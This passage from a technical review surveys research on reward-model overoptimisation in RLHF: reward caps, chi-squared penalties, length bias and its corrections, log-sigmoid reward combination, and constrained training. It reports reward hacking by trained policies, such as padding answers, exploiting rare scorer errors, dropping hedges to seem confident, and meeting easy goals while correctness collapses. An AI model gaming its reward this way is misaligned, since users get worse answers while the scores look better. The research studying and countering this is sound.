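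Kwa and colleagues studied the average quality of answers that score above a threshold, which in the limit is also the average quality of a policy whose reward is capped at that threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises, because almost every answer that passes does so through error. A very high cap can therefore lose all the benefit of a lower one. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average keeps growing.

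### A rare error and a common one

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which the effect of a cap is easy to calculate. A prompt has three possible outputs. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which is strongest in the third output.

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
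| One | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Three | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reference policy's average quality is 0.743. The scorer looks good on the reference policy's outputs, with a correlation of 0.88 between score and quality. But the worst output has the highest score, so the unshaped policy's quality approaches 0.40 as β goes to zero.

Gans does not consider caps, but their effect follows from the limit above. With a cap at 0.60, outputs one and three both reach the cap and keep their original proportions of 49 to 2, so the average quality is (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4) / 0.51, or 0.88. A cap at or below 0.48 gives all three outputs the same reward, so the average quality stays at 0.743. With a cap above 0.62, only output three can reach the highest reward, and the average quality falls to 0.40 again.

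The next table gives the best policy's true quality at several values of β.

| β | No shaping | Sigmoid | Cap at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Limit at zero | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Without shaping, quality rises and then collapses, much like Gao and colleagues' gold score. The sigmoid produces the same rise and fall at smaller values of β, because these scores are so close together that the sigmoid is almost a straight line between them and mostly just shrinks their differences. When β is 0.1, the cap has no advantage because the penalty is already strong enough to keep output three rare.

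Swapping the reference probabilities of outputs one and three makes the overrated output appear 49% of the time and the best one 2% of the time. The cap at 0.60 still leaves only outputs one and three, but now in a ratio of 2 to 49, so the average quality falls to 0.42. That is barely better than the 0.40 without a cap and worse than the reference policy's 0.508 before training. Any cap low enough to avoid this loss gives all three outputs the same reward, so the policy learns nothing.

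*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a similar model with five outputs and two scorers. The reference policy produces the outputs with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the expected quality under this policy is 0.31. The first scorer overrates the two rarest outputs, giving them 0.92 and 1.00, while the best output gets 0.80. The second scorer gives 0.90 to the most common output, whose true quality is 0, and 0.85 to the best one.

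With the first scorer, true quality rises to about 0.67 as the KL penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40 when β reaches 0.05. Best-of-n sampling reaches 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. With the second scorer, quality falls from the start under both methods. The limit formula gives the effect of adding a cap at the best output's score:

| Example | Reference quality | Limit without a cap | Cap | Limit with the cap |
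|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outputs, rare error | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Three outputs, common error | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Five outputs, rare errors | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Five outputs, common error | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The capped policies end up better than the uncapped ones ever were when scoring errors are rare. If an error is common, the cap limits the damage, but the policy still ends up worse than it started.

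Developers can check which case they are in before training by sampling answers from the reference policy, keeping those that score above a proposed cap, and asking people to rate them. If the passing answers are no better than the rest, the cap will not make the scorer useful. The check requires many samples when very few answers pass, and it has to cover many prompts, because an error that is rare for one kind of question may be common for another.

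### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy leaves the reward alone and changes the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the policy's average of

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared divergence is far larger when a policy concentrates on very rare outputs. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in a million tries has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million reduced the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raised the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million. The gain in average score is at most the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores times the square root of the chi-squared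 divergence. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore impossible under a chi-squared limit whenever that standard deviation is finite.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee about true quality as well. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy score and true quality on the reference policy's outputs, and suppose it is positive. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

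gain in true quality ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise the proxy score minus a multiple of √χ². The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is better.

In the three-output example with the rare error, the correlation ρ is 0.88. Capping the reward at 0.60 produces a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.96. The theorem guarantees that this policy has a quality of at least 0.83, and its actual quality is 0.88. A chi-squared penalty of the right strength does almost as well, at 0.878, and the best KL penalty reaches 0.862. But if the chi-squared penalty is too weak, the policy also ends up choosing output three, with a quality of 0.40. When the error is common, ρ is −0.81 and the theorem does not apply. A chi-squared penalty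 therefore has much the same weakness as a cap, because both rely on the scorer being right about most of the outputs the reference policy already produces.

The experimental evidence that a chi-squared penalty works better than a KL penalty for chatbots is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and measured true quality with a larger one. The median true score was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The last two scores differ by 0.13, which is less than half the standard deviation of the KL results across five runs (0.27).

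Their larger gains came from penalising differences in the situations the policy reached, as well as in the actions it chose, in tasks with many steps. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, penalties on actions alone did not improve on the reference policy, whereas penalties on situations and actions together cut its losses by about a third with either divergence. For a chatbot giving a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

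Zhang and colleagues tested a wider family, the Rényi divergences, in which the divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). To create heavy tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking but greatly exaggerates the highest scores, which a sigmoid would compress. Under a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. However, all the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its shape.

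## Chatbots that learn to write longer answers

A cap on the reward works best against rare scoring errors, but a reward model's preference for long answers is a common one. It can affect any comparison between answers of different lengths, and a language model can exploit it by writing more. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes wordiness as the most common form of reward hacking in practice. Extra length isn't always a fault, though, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

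### Why reward models favour long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by users' votes, and RLCD contains artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs.

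The reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong one. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the highest correlation even though its data had the smallest imbalance, so the imbalance can't fully explain the correlation.

Singhal and colleagues looked for other causes by tracking the score difference for each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the models never learned to tell the two answers apart. When a model did score one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not that was the preferred answer. Length is easy to detect, and it probably dominated the scores because the models learned so little else.

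The team balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, with mixed results. For Stack, this cut the correlation to −0.09 but lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 62%. For WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. For RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Training then magnifies the preference. Suppose a scorer adds half a point for every 100 extra tokens. By the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of giving an answer 100 tokens longer over an equally good shorter one by about 150. Writing more also requires no new knowledge, whereas a small model may be unable to make its answers more accurate.

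Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem, although it uses no separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted the reward implied by the trained policy's probabilities. Length was a better predictor in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but quality still rose and then fell as the divergence increased.

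### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against their reward models. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. They also trained policies without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals a target L.

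The table gives the results. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, with OpenAI models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
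| Win rate, longest of 8 untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward was no better than a rule about length, but the improvement may still have had value. The judges may have favoured long answers, yet picking the longest of eight answers barely helped on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policies' answers. Without a KL penalty, the length-only win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length.

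They also tried to stop answers from getting longer during PPO with a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and a rule that dropped overlong answers. Every version that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting model. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss of quality, but on the other two datasets it produced a worse policy than standard PPO. The length penalty prevented the reward from improving at all on WebGPT and Stack.

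The models were small, and the WebGPT scorer ranked only 62% of test pairs correctly, so the results are best read as a warning about weak scorers from 2023.

### Comparing policies at the same length

If judges also favour length, a policy may have a higher win rate only because it writes longer answers. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted each policy's quality against its average answer length and compared the best results each method achieved at each length. A method is better if it achieves higher quality at the same length.

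*ODIN* started from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and trained the reward model on about 22,000 comparisons. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. The quality score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/prompts, so 50 meant no improvement. For PPO, the paper lists a grid of 324 combinations of learning rate, KL coefficient, ratio clip, batch size and reward clip, though the runs with the weakest KL penalty were not finished. *ODIN* also used ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward for a sampled answer with the reward for the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

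A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered their quality. Tightening the clip on PPO's probability ratio raised the curve by about 2.5 points when the reward was unclipped, but had an erratic effect when the reward was clipped.

The reward clip limited scores to between −c and c. Chen and colleagues tried limits of 2 and 4 with PPO, and a well-chosen limit improved quality at lengths close to Vicuna's. With ReMax, a limit of 1 held back learning. They concluded that clipping needs careful tuning. This may be partly because they applied the same limit to every prompt without centring the scores.

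The length penalty subtracted α times the number of tokens from the reward. It raised the curve for both algorithms, but less than the new scorer did.

### Why a cap can't tell length from quality

To see why clipping and a length penalty act so differently, suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus one point for every 100 tokens.

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Score | Cap at 4 | Penalty of 1 per 100 tokens | Penalty of 2 per 100 tokens |
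|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, good | 3 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Long, weak | 1 | 300 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Very long, weak | 1 | 600 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Long, excellent | 4 | 400 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The short good answer and the long weak one both score 4. The output of a cap, a threshold or a sigmoid depends only on the score, so both answers get the same reward. The cap removes the incentive to stretch the weak answer from 300 tokens to 600, but it also removes the incentive to write the excellent answer. With the cap and a KL penalty, the policy would keep all four answers in their original proportions.

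A length penalty uses the token count as well as the score, so it can separate the tied answers. With the right coefficient, it recovers true quality exactly in this example. If the coefficient is too large, the short good answer scores higher than the excellent one. Real scorers have no single right coefficient, because the relationship between score and length changes as the policy changes.

### A reward model with two heads

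ODIN is meant to remove length from the score before reinforcement learning starts. Its reward model has two output heads that compute a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L from the same internal state. During training, the model uses the sum of the two scores to predict which answer raters preferred, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Two further loss terms train the heads to measure different things.

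The first term is |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. It is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The second term penalises overlap between the weights of the two heads. Since a quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, Chen and colleagues also fix the size of the weights. After training, they discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

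The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Neither model was much more accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which would have been right 66% of the time.

The new scorer also favored longer answers more than its correlation with length suggests. When raters preferred the longer answer, it agreed with them 82% of the time, compared with 45% when they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary scorer. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it can be close to zero even if longer answers to the same prompt tend to score higher.

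Even so, policies trained with ODIN had the best curves at lengths of 210 tokens or more, although the other methods had the benefit of clipping, length penalties and more tuning. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts from policies matched for length and preferred ODIN's at every length tested. When a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens, while a policy trained with an ordinary scorer and a length penalty took 69, including an offer of further help. These experiments used one base model and one set of preferences, and ODIN did poorly in Fu and colleagues' later comparison.

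### Length bias in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three of the recent models come from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

For each school maths problem, the team compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of similar length, then with a correct answer rewritten to be almost three times as long. A scorer that measured only correctness would do equally well on both comparisons.

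| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, wordy | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of the same length, so its 83.7% came from length alone. The four recent models were biased against long answers, and the Allen Institute's model scored a wrong answer above a wordy correct one 44% of the time. The four models' developers had selected training data to reduce the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

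However, the direction of the bias depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the four recent models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47.

### Removing a direction from the scorer

Fein and colleagues point out that bounded rewards can't remove one particular bias, so they change the scorer's internal state instead. To correct for length, they run the scorer on wordy and concise correct answers and record its final internal state, a long list of numbers, for each. They average the states in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. For any new answer with state h, they replace h with

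h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The scorer then computes its score as usual. If its last layer is linear, the correction works like a length penalty that uses the scorer's own internal measure of wordiness. It requires a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The length correction closed most of the gap for three of the recent models, but only about a quarter of it for Skywork-Llama-8B. The same method worked well against a bias towards sounding certain. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 23 points on average, and the correction reduced this penalty to about zero. But it also weakened a sensible preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones. On maths problems that Skywork-Llama-8B could judge correctly, the model preferred the direct answer every time before the correction, but only 60%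 of the time afterwards.

Results for the order of multiple-choice options were mixed. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 8.

The correction failed for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, because it also reduced useful deference. When users suggested a wrong answer to a question that a scorer could otherwise judge correctly, the scorers favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. On one set of questions, removing the direction reduced this from 37% to 16% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But when the scorer was wrong and the user was right, its agreement with the user also fell, from 57% to 17%.

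All five scorers also scored text somewhat differently depending on which language model's style it was in. For example, each tended to favour text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content to be corrected along one direction. Their evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy, because in a separate test, a simple classifier detected style at close to chance in four of the five scorers once one direction was removed.

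Combining the corrections for length, hedging and answer order reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2.

The length correction also improved the scorers' choices only slightly. When they chose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the recent models changed by at most 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected choices for four scorers and the original choices for the Allen Institute's scorer. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against the corrected scorers, so their results don't show how much exploitation the method would prevent during reinforcement learning.

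### When shorter answers become overconfident

Removing the reward for length can also push a policy towards another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The pattern held across four runs at each setting.

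A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and this scorer already lowers the score for it, so the penalty increased the policy's incentive to drop it. The penalties were also heavy compared with those of Chen and colleagues, whose largest was 0.1 points per 100 tokens, although the two scorers use different scales.

A test on a fixed set of answers would miss this problem, because it appears only when a policy starts producing different answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a published correction that removed the correlation between score and length on a test set, but length bias returned in best-of-n sampling with three of four reward models. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating or strengthening another. They recommend optimising at least two different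 starting models against the corrected scorer, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

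## Making chatbots helpful and harmless with a log-sigmoid reward

A chatbot that answers every request will sometimes help people do damage, but refusing every request would make it harmless and useless. Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then reward the policy with a weighted sum of the two scores. The policy can then exploit either reward model, and a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on the other. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed centring each score and applying the log-sigmoid to it before adding the two. They derived this function from a definition of a good answer.

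### Deriving the reward

Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Training should then make the policy produce the answers that the reference policy would give, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y, given that it is good, is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets developers control how strongly training favours good answers, which gives a target policy proportional to

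π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

If the policy receives a reward u, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u/β). The two expressions match when exp(u) equals P(good | x, y), so the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. The Bradley-Terry model gives this probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The reward is therefore

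u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

When β is 1, the best policy is equivalent to sampling answers from the reference policy, having a rater compare each one with the reference answer, and keeping only the winners. When β is 0.1, an answer has to win ten independent comparisons to be kept. The log-sigmoid reward therefore selects answers as a threshold reward does, but more gradually.

The derivation assumes that the scorer's probabilities are correct. If the scorer assigns a probability close to 1 that an incoherent response beats the reference answer, the transform gives that response a high reward.

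### From 99% to 99.9%

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 99.9% chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's lead in score over the reference is the logarithm of its odds of winning, so the two leads are log 99 = 4.60 and log 999 = 6.91. With the raw score and β = 1, optimisation multiplies the second answer's odds relative to the first by e^2.31, or about 10. With the log-sigmoid transform, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned scorer can reliably tell such answers apart, and if the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between them.

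The transform changes the reward differences between poor answers much less. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 1% to 10% increases the raw score by ln 11 (about 2.4) and the transformed score by ln 10 (about 2.3). The policy therefore still gains a lot by improving its worst answers.

A smaller β widens the gap at high scores. In the helpfulness experiments, the weakest KL penalty had a β of about 0.09 for the raw score and 0.02 for the transformed score. If training reached the optimum at these settings, going from 99% to 99.9% would multiply the odds by about 250 billion under the raw score and by 1.6 under the transformed score.

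### Adding scores as a logical AND

To combine two properties, Wang and colleagues give each its own reference answer and assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on the two properties are independent. The probability that an answer is good on both is then the product of the probabilities that it is good on each. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding the transformed scores rewards answers for being good on both properties.

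In their example, one answer does well on both properties, while another does very well on one and poorly on the other.

| | Chance of winning on A | Chance of winning on B | Odds multiplied | Probabilities multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided answer | 45% | 99% | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

Adding raw scores amounts to multiplying odds, so when β is 1, optimisation leaves the ratio between the two answers unchanged. If the scores are transformed first, adding them multiplies probabilities instead, which favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

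The log-sigmoid is never positive, so no amount of helpfulness can cancel out a serious harm. An answer with a 1% chance of passing on harmlessness has a total reward of at most log 0.01, or about −4.6. With a sum of ordinary sigmoids, helpfulness could make up for harm. An answer certain to pass on helpfulness and certain to fail on harmlessness would get a reward of 1, the same as an answer with a 50% chance of passing on each.

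Treating the two judgments as independent is a simplification. If half of all raters reject an answer on both counts and the other half accept it on both, its chance of passing both is 50%, but multiplying the two separate 50% chances gives 25%.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues used two sets of human preferences collected by Anthropic, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained the reward models on half of each set and used the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model from a later Google family, already trained to imitate the preferred answers in the helpfulness data.

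They trained with PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths (β). For helpfulness, they used eight values of β from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw score and eight from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed score. For harmlessness, they used six values with each score. The transformed score needed weaker penalties to reach the same KL divergence, because moving the policy further gains little once the reward saturates. It was therefore fairer to compare policies at equal divergence than at equal β.

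Two evaluator models outside the training loop estimated true quality. The first, T5-XXL, was a much larger model trained on the same preference data. An answer counted as a win if T5-XXL rated it above 85% of the starting model's answers to the same prompt for helpfulness, or above 95% for harmlessness. The second, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, compared each answer directly with one from the starting model. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict determined the winner.

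Training on the transformed score produced higher win rates under both judges at every KL divergence. At matched divergences, it also led to fewer answers with very high proxy scores and fewer with very low ones.

The agreement between judges makes the result more convincing, though neither judge was fully independent. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the scorers and could share their biases, and PaLM 2 came from the same model family as the policy. The study had no human raters. Fu and colleagues later found that the log-sigmoid had a length-controlled win rate of 48%, compared with 71% for an ordinary sigmoid of the centred score.

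### Lists and referrals to professionals

Wang and colleagues also measured two habits that the raw scores encouraged. Policies trained for helpfulness increasingly wrote their answers as lists. Policies trained for harmlessness told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and at high KL divergences they gave similar answers to quite different questions.

The team found the second habit by grouping a heavily optimised policy's answers by topic. By far the most common topic was advice to talk to some kind of professional. They then counted the answers that contained one of seven words, such as "therapist", "counselor" or "police". Both habits became much less common with the transformed score.

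This is a crude measure, since some medical questions do call for a doctor, and a list can be the clearest format. The scorers may also still give higher scores to answers with these habits. Once an answer scores well above the reference answer, a list or a referral adds almost no reward, but either can still help a weak answer reach that level.

### Training for both properties at once

In the experiments that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the policy trained only on prompts from the helpfulness data, because the two aims conflict. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, for which the team tried nine weightings and reported the best. An answer counted as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

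The transformed sum did better both in PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers, where transforming a single score would have had no effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement in best-of-n sampling and lightly optimised PPO policies mainly to the logical AND, because both leave little room for exploitation. The gap was much larger at high KL divergences, where the policies trained on raw scores got worse.

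Training on the sum of the raw scores also led to worse exploitation than training on one score alone. The policy pushed its harmlessness score very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. It then exploited the helpfulness scorer more heavily to keep that score up.

Part of the advantage comes from how the team measured success. They required an answer to pass on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is almost exactly what the transformed sum optimises. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness might judge the policies differently.

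### When the easier goal wins

Later work shows that combining rewards can cause problems even when every scorer is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studied training that rewards a main goal, such as a correct answer, alongside an easier secondary one, such as a short answer. When no reward had priority, the policy learned to satisfy the secondary goal almost every time, while its correctness collapsed and the total reward kept rising. This happened across several models, tasks and ways of combining rewards. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards goals that are easier or give more frequent feedback.

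A logical AND does not give the main goal priority either. Suppose the policy's current answer style has a 50% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being short enough, for a product of 0.05. A terse style with a 10% chance of being correct and a 90% chance of being short enough has a product of 0.09, so the transformed sum would be higher for the terse style.

*GDPO* (2026) addresses a related loss of information in GRPO, which standardises the total reward within each group of answers. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first answer fails both tests, the second gets the same standardised reward whether it passes one or both. GDPO standardises each test's reward separately before adding them, so passing both counts for twice as much. In a tool-use task, this improved both correctness and formatting. The combined reward is still a sum, so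 success on one goal can offset failure on another.

### Choosing the reference level

The log-sigmoid works only if the reference score is set at a sensible level. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the rater would prefer the reference answer. The slope is close to 1 when the raw score is far below the reference score, where the transformed score is roughly the raw score minus a constant, and close to 0 when the raw score is far above it.

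The next table shows how the level affects a real improvement that raises the score from 1 to 2 and an exploit that raises it from 2 to 8.

| Reference score | Reward gained, 1 to 2 | Reward gained, 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No transform | 1 | 6 |
| 6 (too high) | 0.99 | 3.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| −3 (too low) | 0.011 | 0.007 |

If the reference is too high, the exploit still adds almost four times as much reward as the improvement. If it is too low, neither change adds much reward, and training stalls while the answers are still poor.

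Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the transform separately on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the formula for the best policy. The log-sigmoid alone, with the reference fixed at zero for every prompt, did worse than the raw score. Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so zero may be too low for one prompt and too high for another. If the reference were too low by the same amount for every prompt, a smaller β could largely compensate, but no single β can correct errors in both directions.

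For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference answer. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. They then calculated the percentile from these two values, assuming a normal distribution.

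When they combined the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, they used the reference levels in place of weights. Lowering one property's reference level makes its reward saturate sooner, so the policy gains more from improving the other. They set both reference levels to the median for best-of-n sampling and raised the helpfulness level to the 75th percentile for PPO. They didn't tune these choices thoroughly.

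Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, avoided choosing a level. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and rewarded a new answer according to the share of them it outscored. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, and stretching or shifting a prompt's scores doesn't change it. It also sets a separate ceiling for each prompt, since an answer that outscores all 100 gets no more reward for scoring even higher. The relationship between score and rank differed across the ten prompts they plotted, so correcting only each prompt's average would not have made the scores comparable.

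On the same Anthropic data, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, this reward gave better win rates at a given KL divergence than the raw score and three other methods. On Reddit summaries it only matched the best of them. Balashankar and colleagues also found that the best shape for the reward depends on how people will use the policy. If an attacker can retry a harmful request and keep the worst of several answers, the reward should rise steeply among poor answers and flatten among good ones, much as the log-sigmoid does. If users will see the best of several answers, the reward should stay flatter among poor answers and rise steeply among good ones.

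### Training to a target score

In an earlier approach, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) measure the value of each score beyond which true quality starts to fall, and train the policy to reach it. They call this value the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both scores and true quality throughout. They fitted a surface to estimate quality from the two scores and used the scores at its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent,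 as targets. The best value for each score depended on the other, and these joint targets worked better than targets found separately.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both average scores to equal their targets. Each score had a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that was adjusted during training. The weight rose when the average score was below its target and fell when it was above, turning negative if needed to push the score back down.

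This version ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the team used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's weights, the same number they used to find the targets. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. A version that only required the scores to reach their targets did almost as well, but its intent score drifted past the target. A version that maximised both scores up to the targets was unstable. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, while 10% too high led to overoptimisation.

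Finding the targets requires measuring true quality, which Wang and colleagues regard as the method's main drawback. Moskovitz and colleagues saved a lot of computation by adjusting the targets during a single run, with a search that tries nearby pairs of targets and moves towards the better ones. The search still had to measure true quality at each step, and it sometimes settled on a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The log-sigmoid needs no such measurements during training, but its reference level must lie in a range where the scorer is reliable, which developers can confirm only by checking true quality.

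The quality measure in these experiments was also artificial. It averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety, which the team chose because their scores rose and then fell as the two rewards increased. The experiments therefore show that the method can keep a policy near a known peak in quality, but not how well it would work with human judgements.

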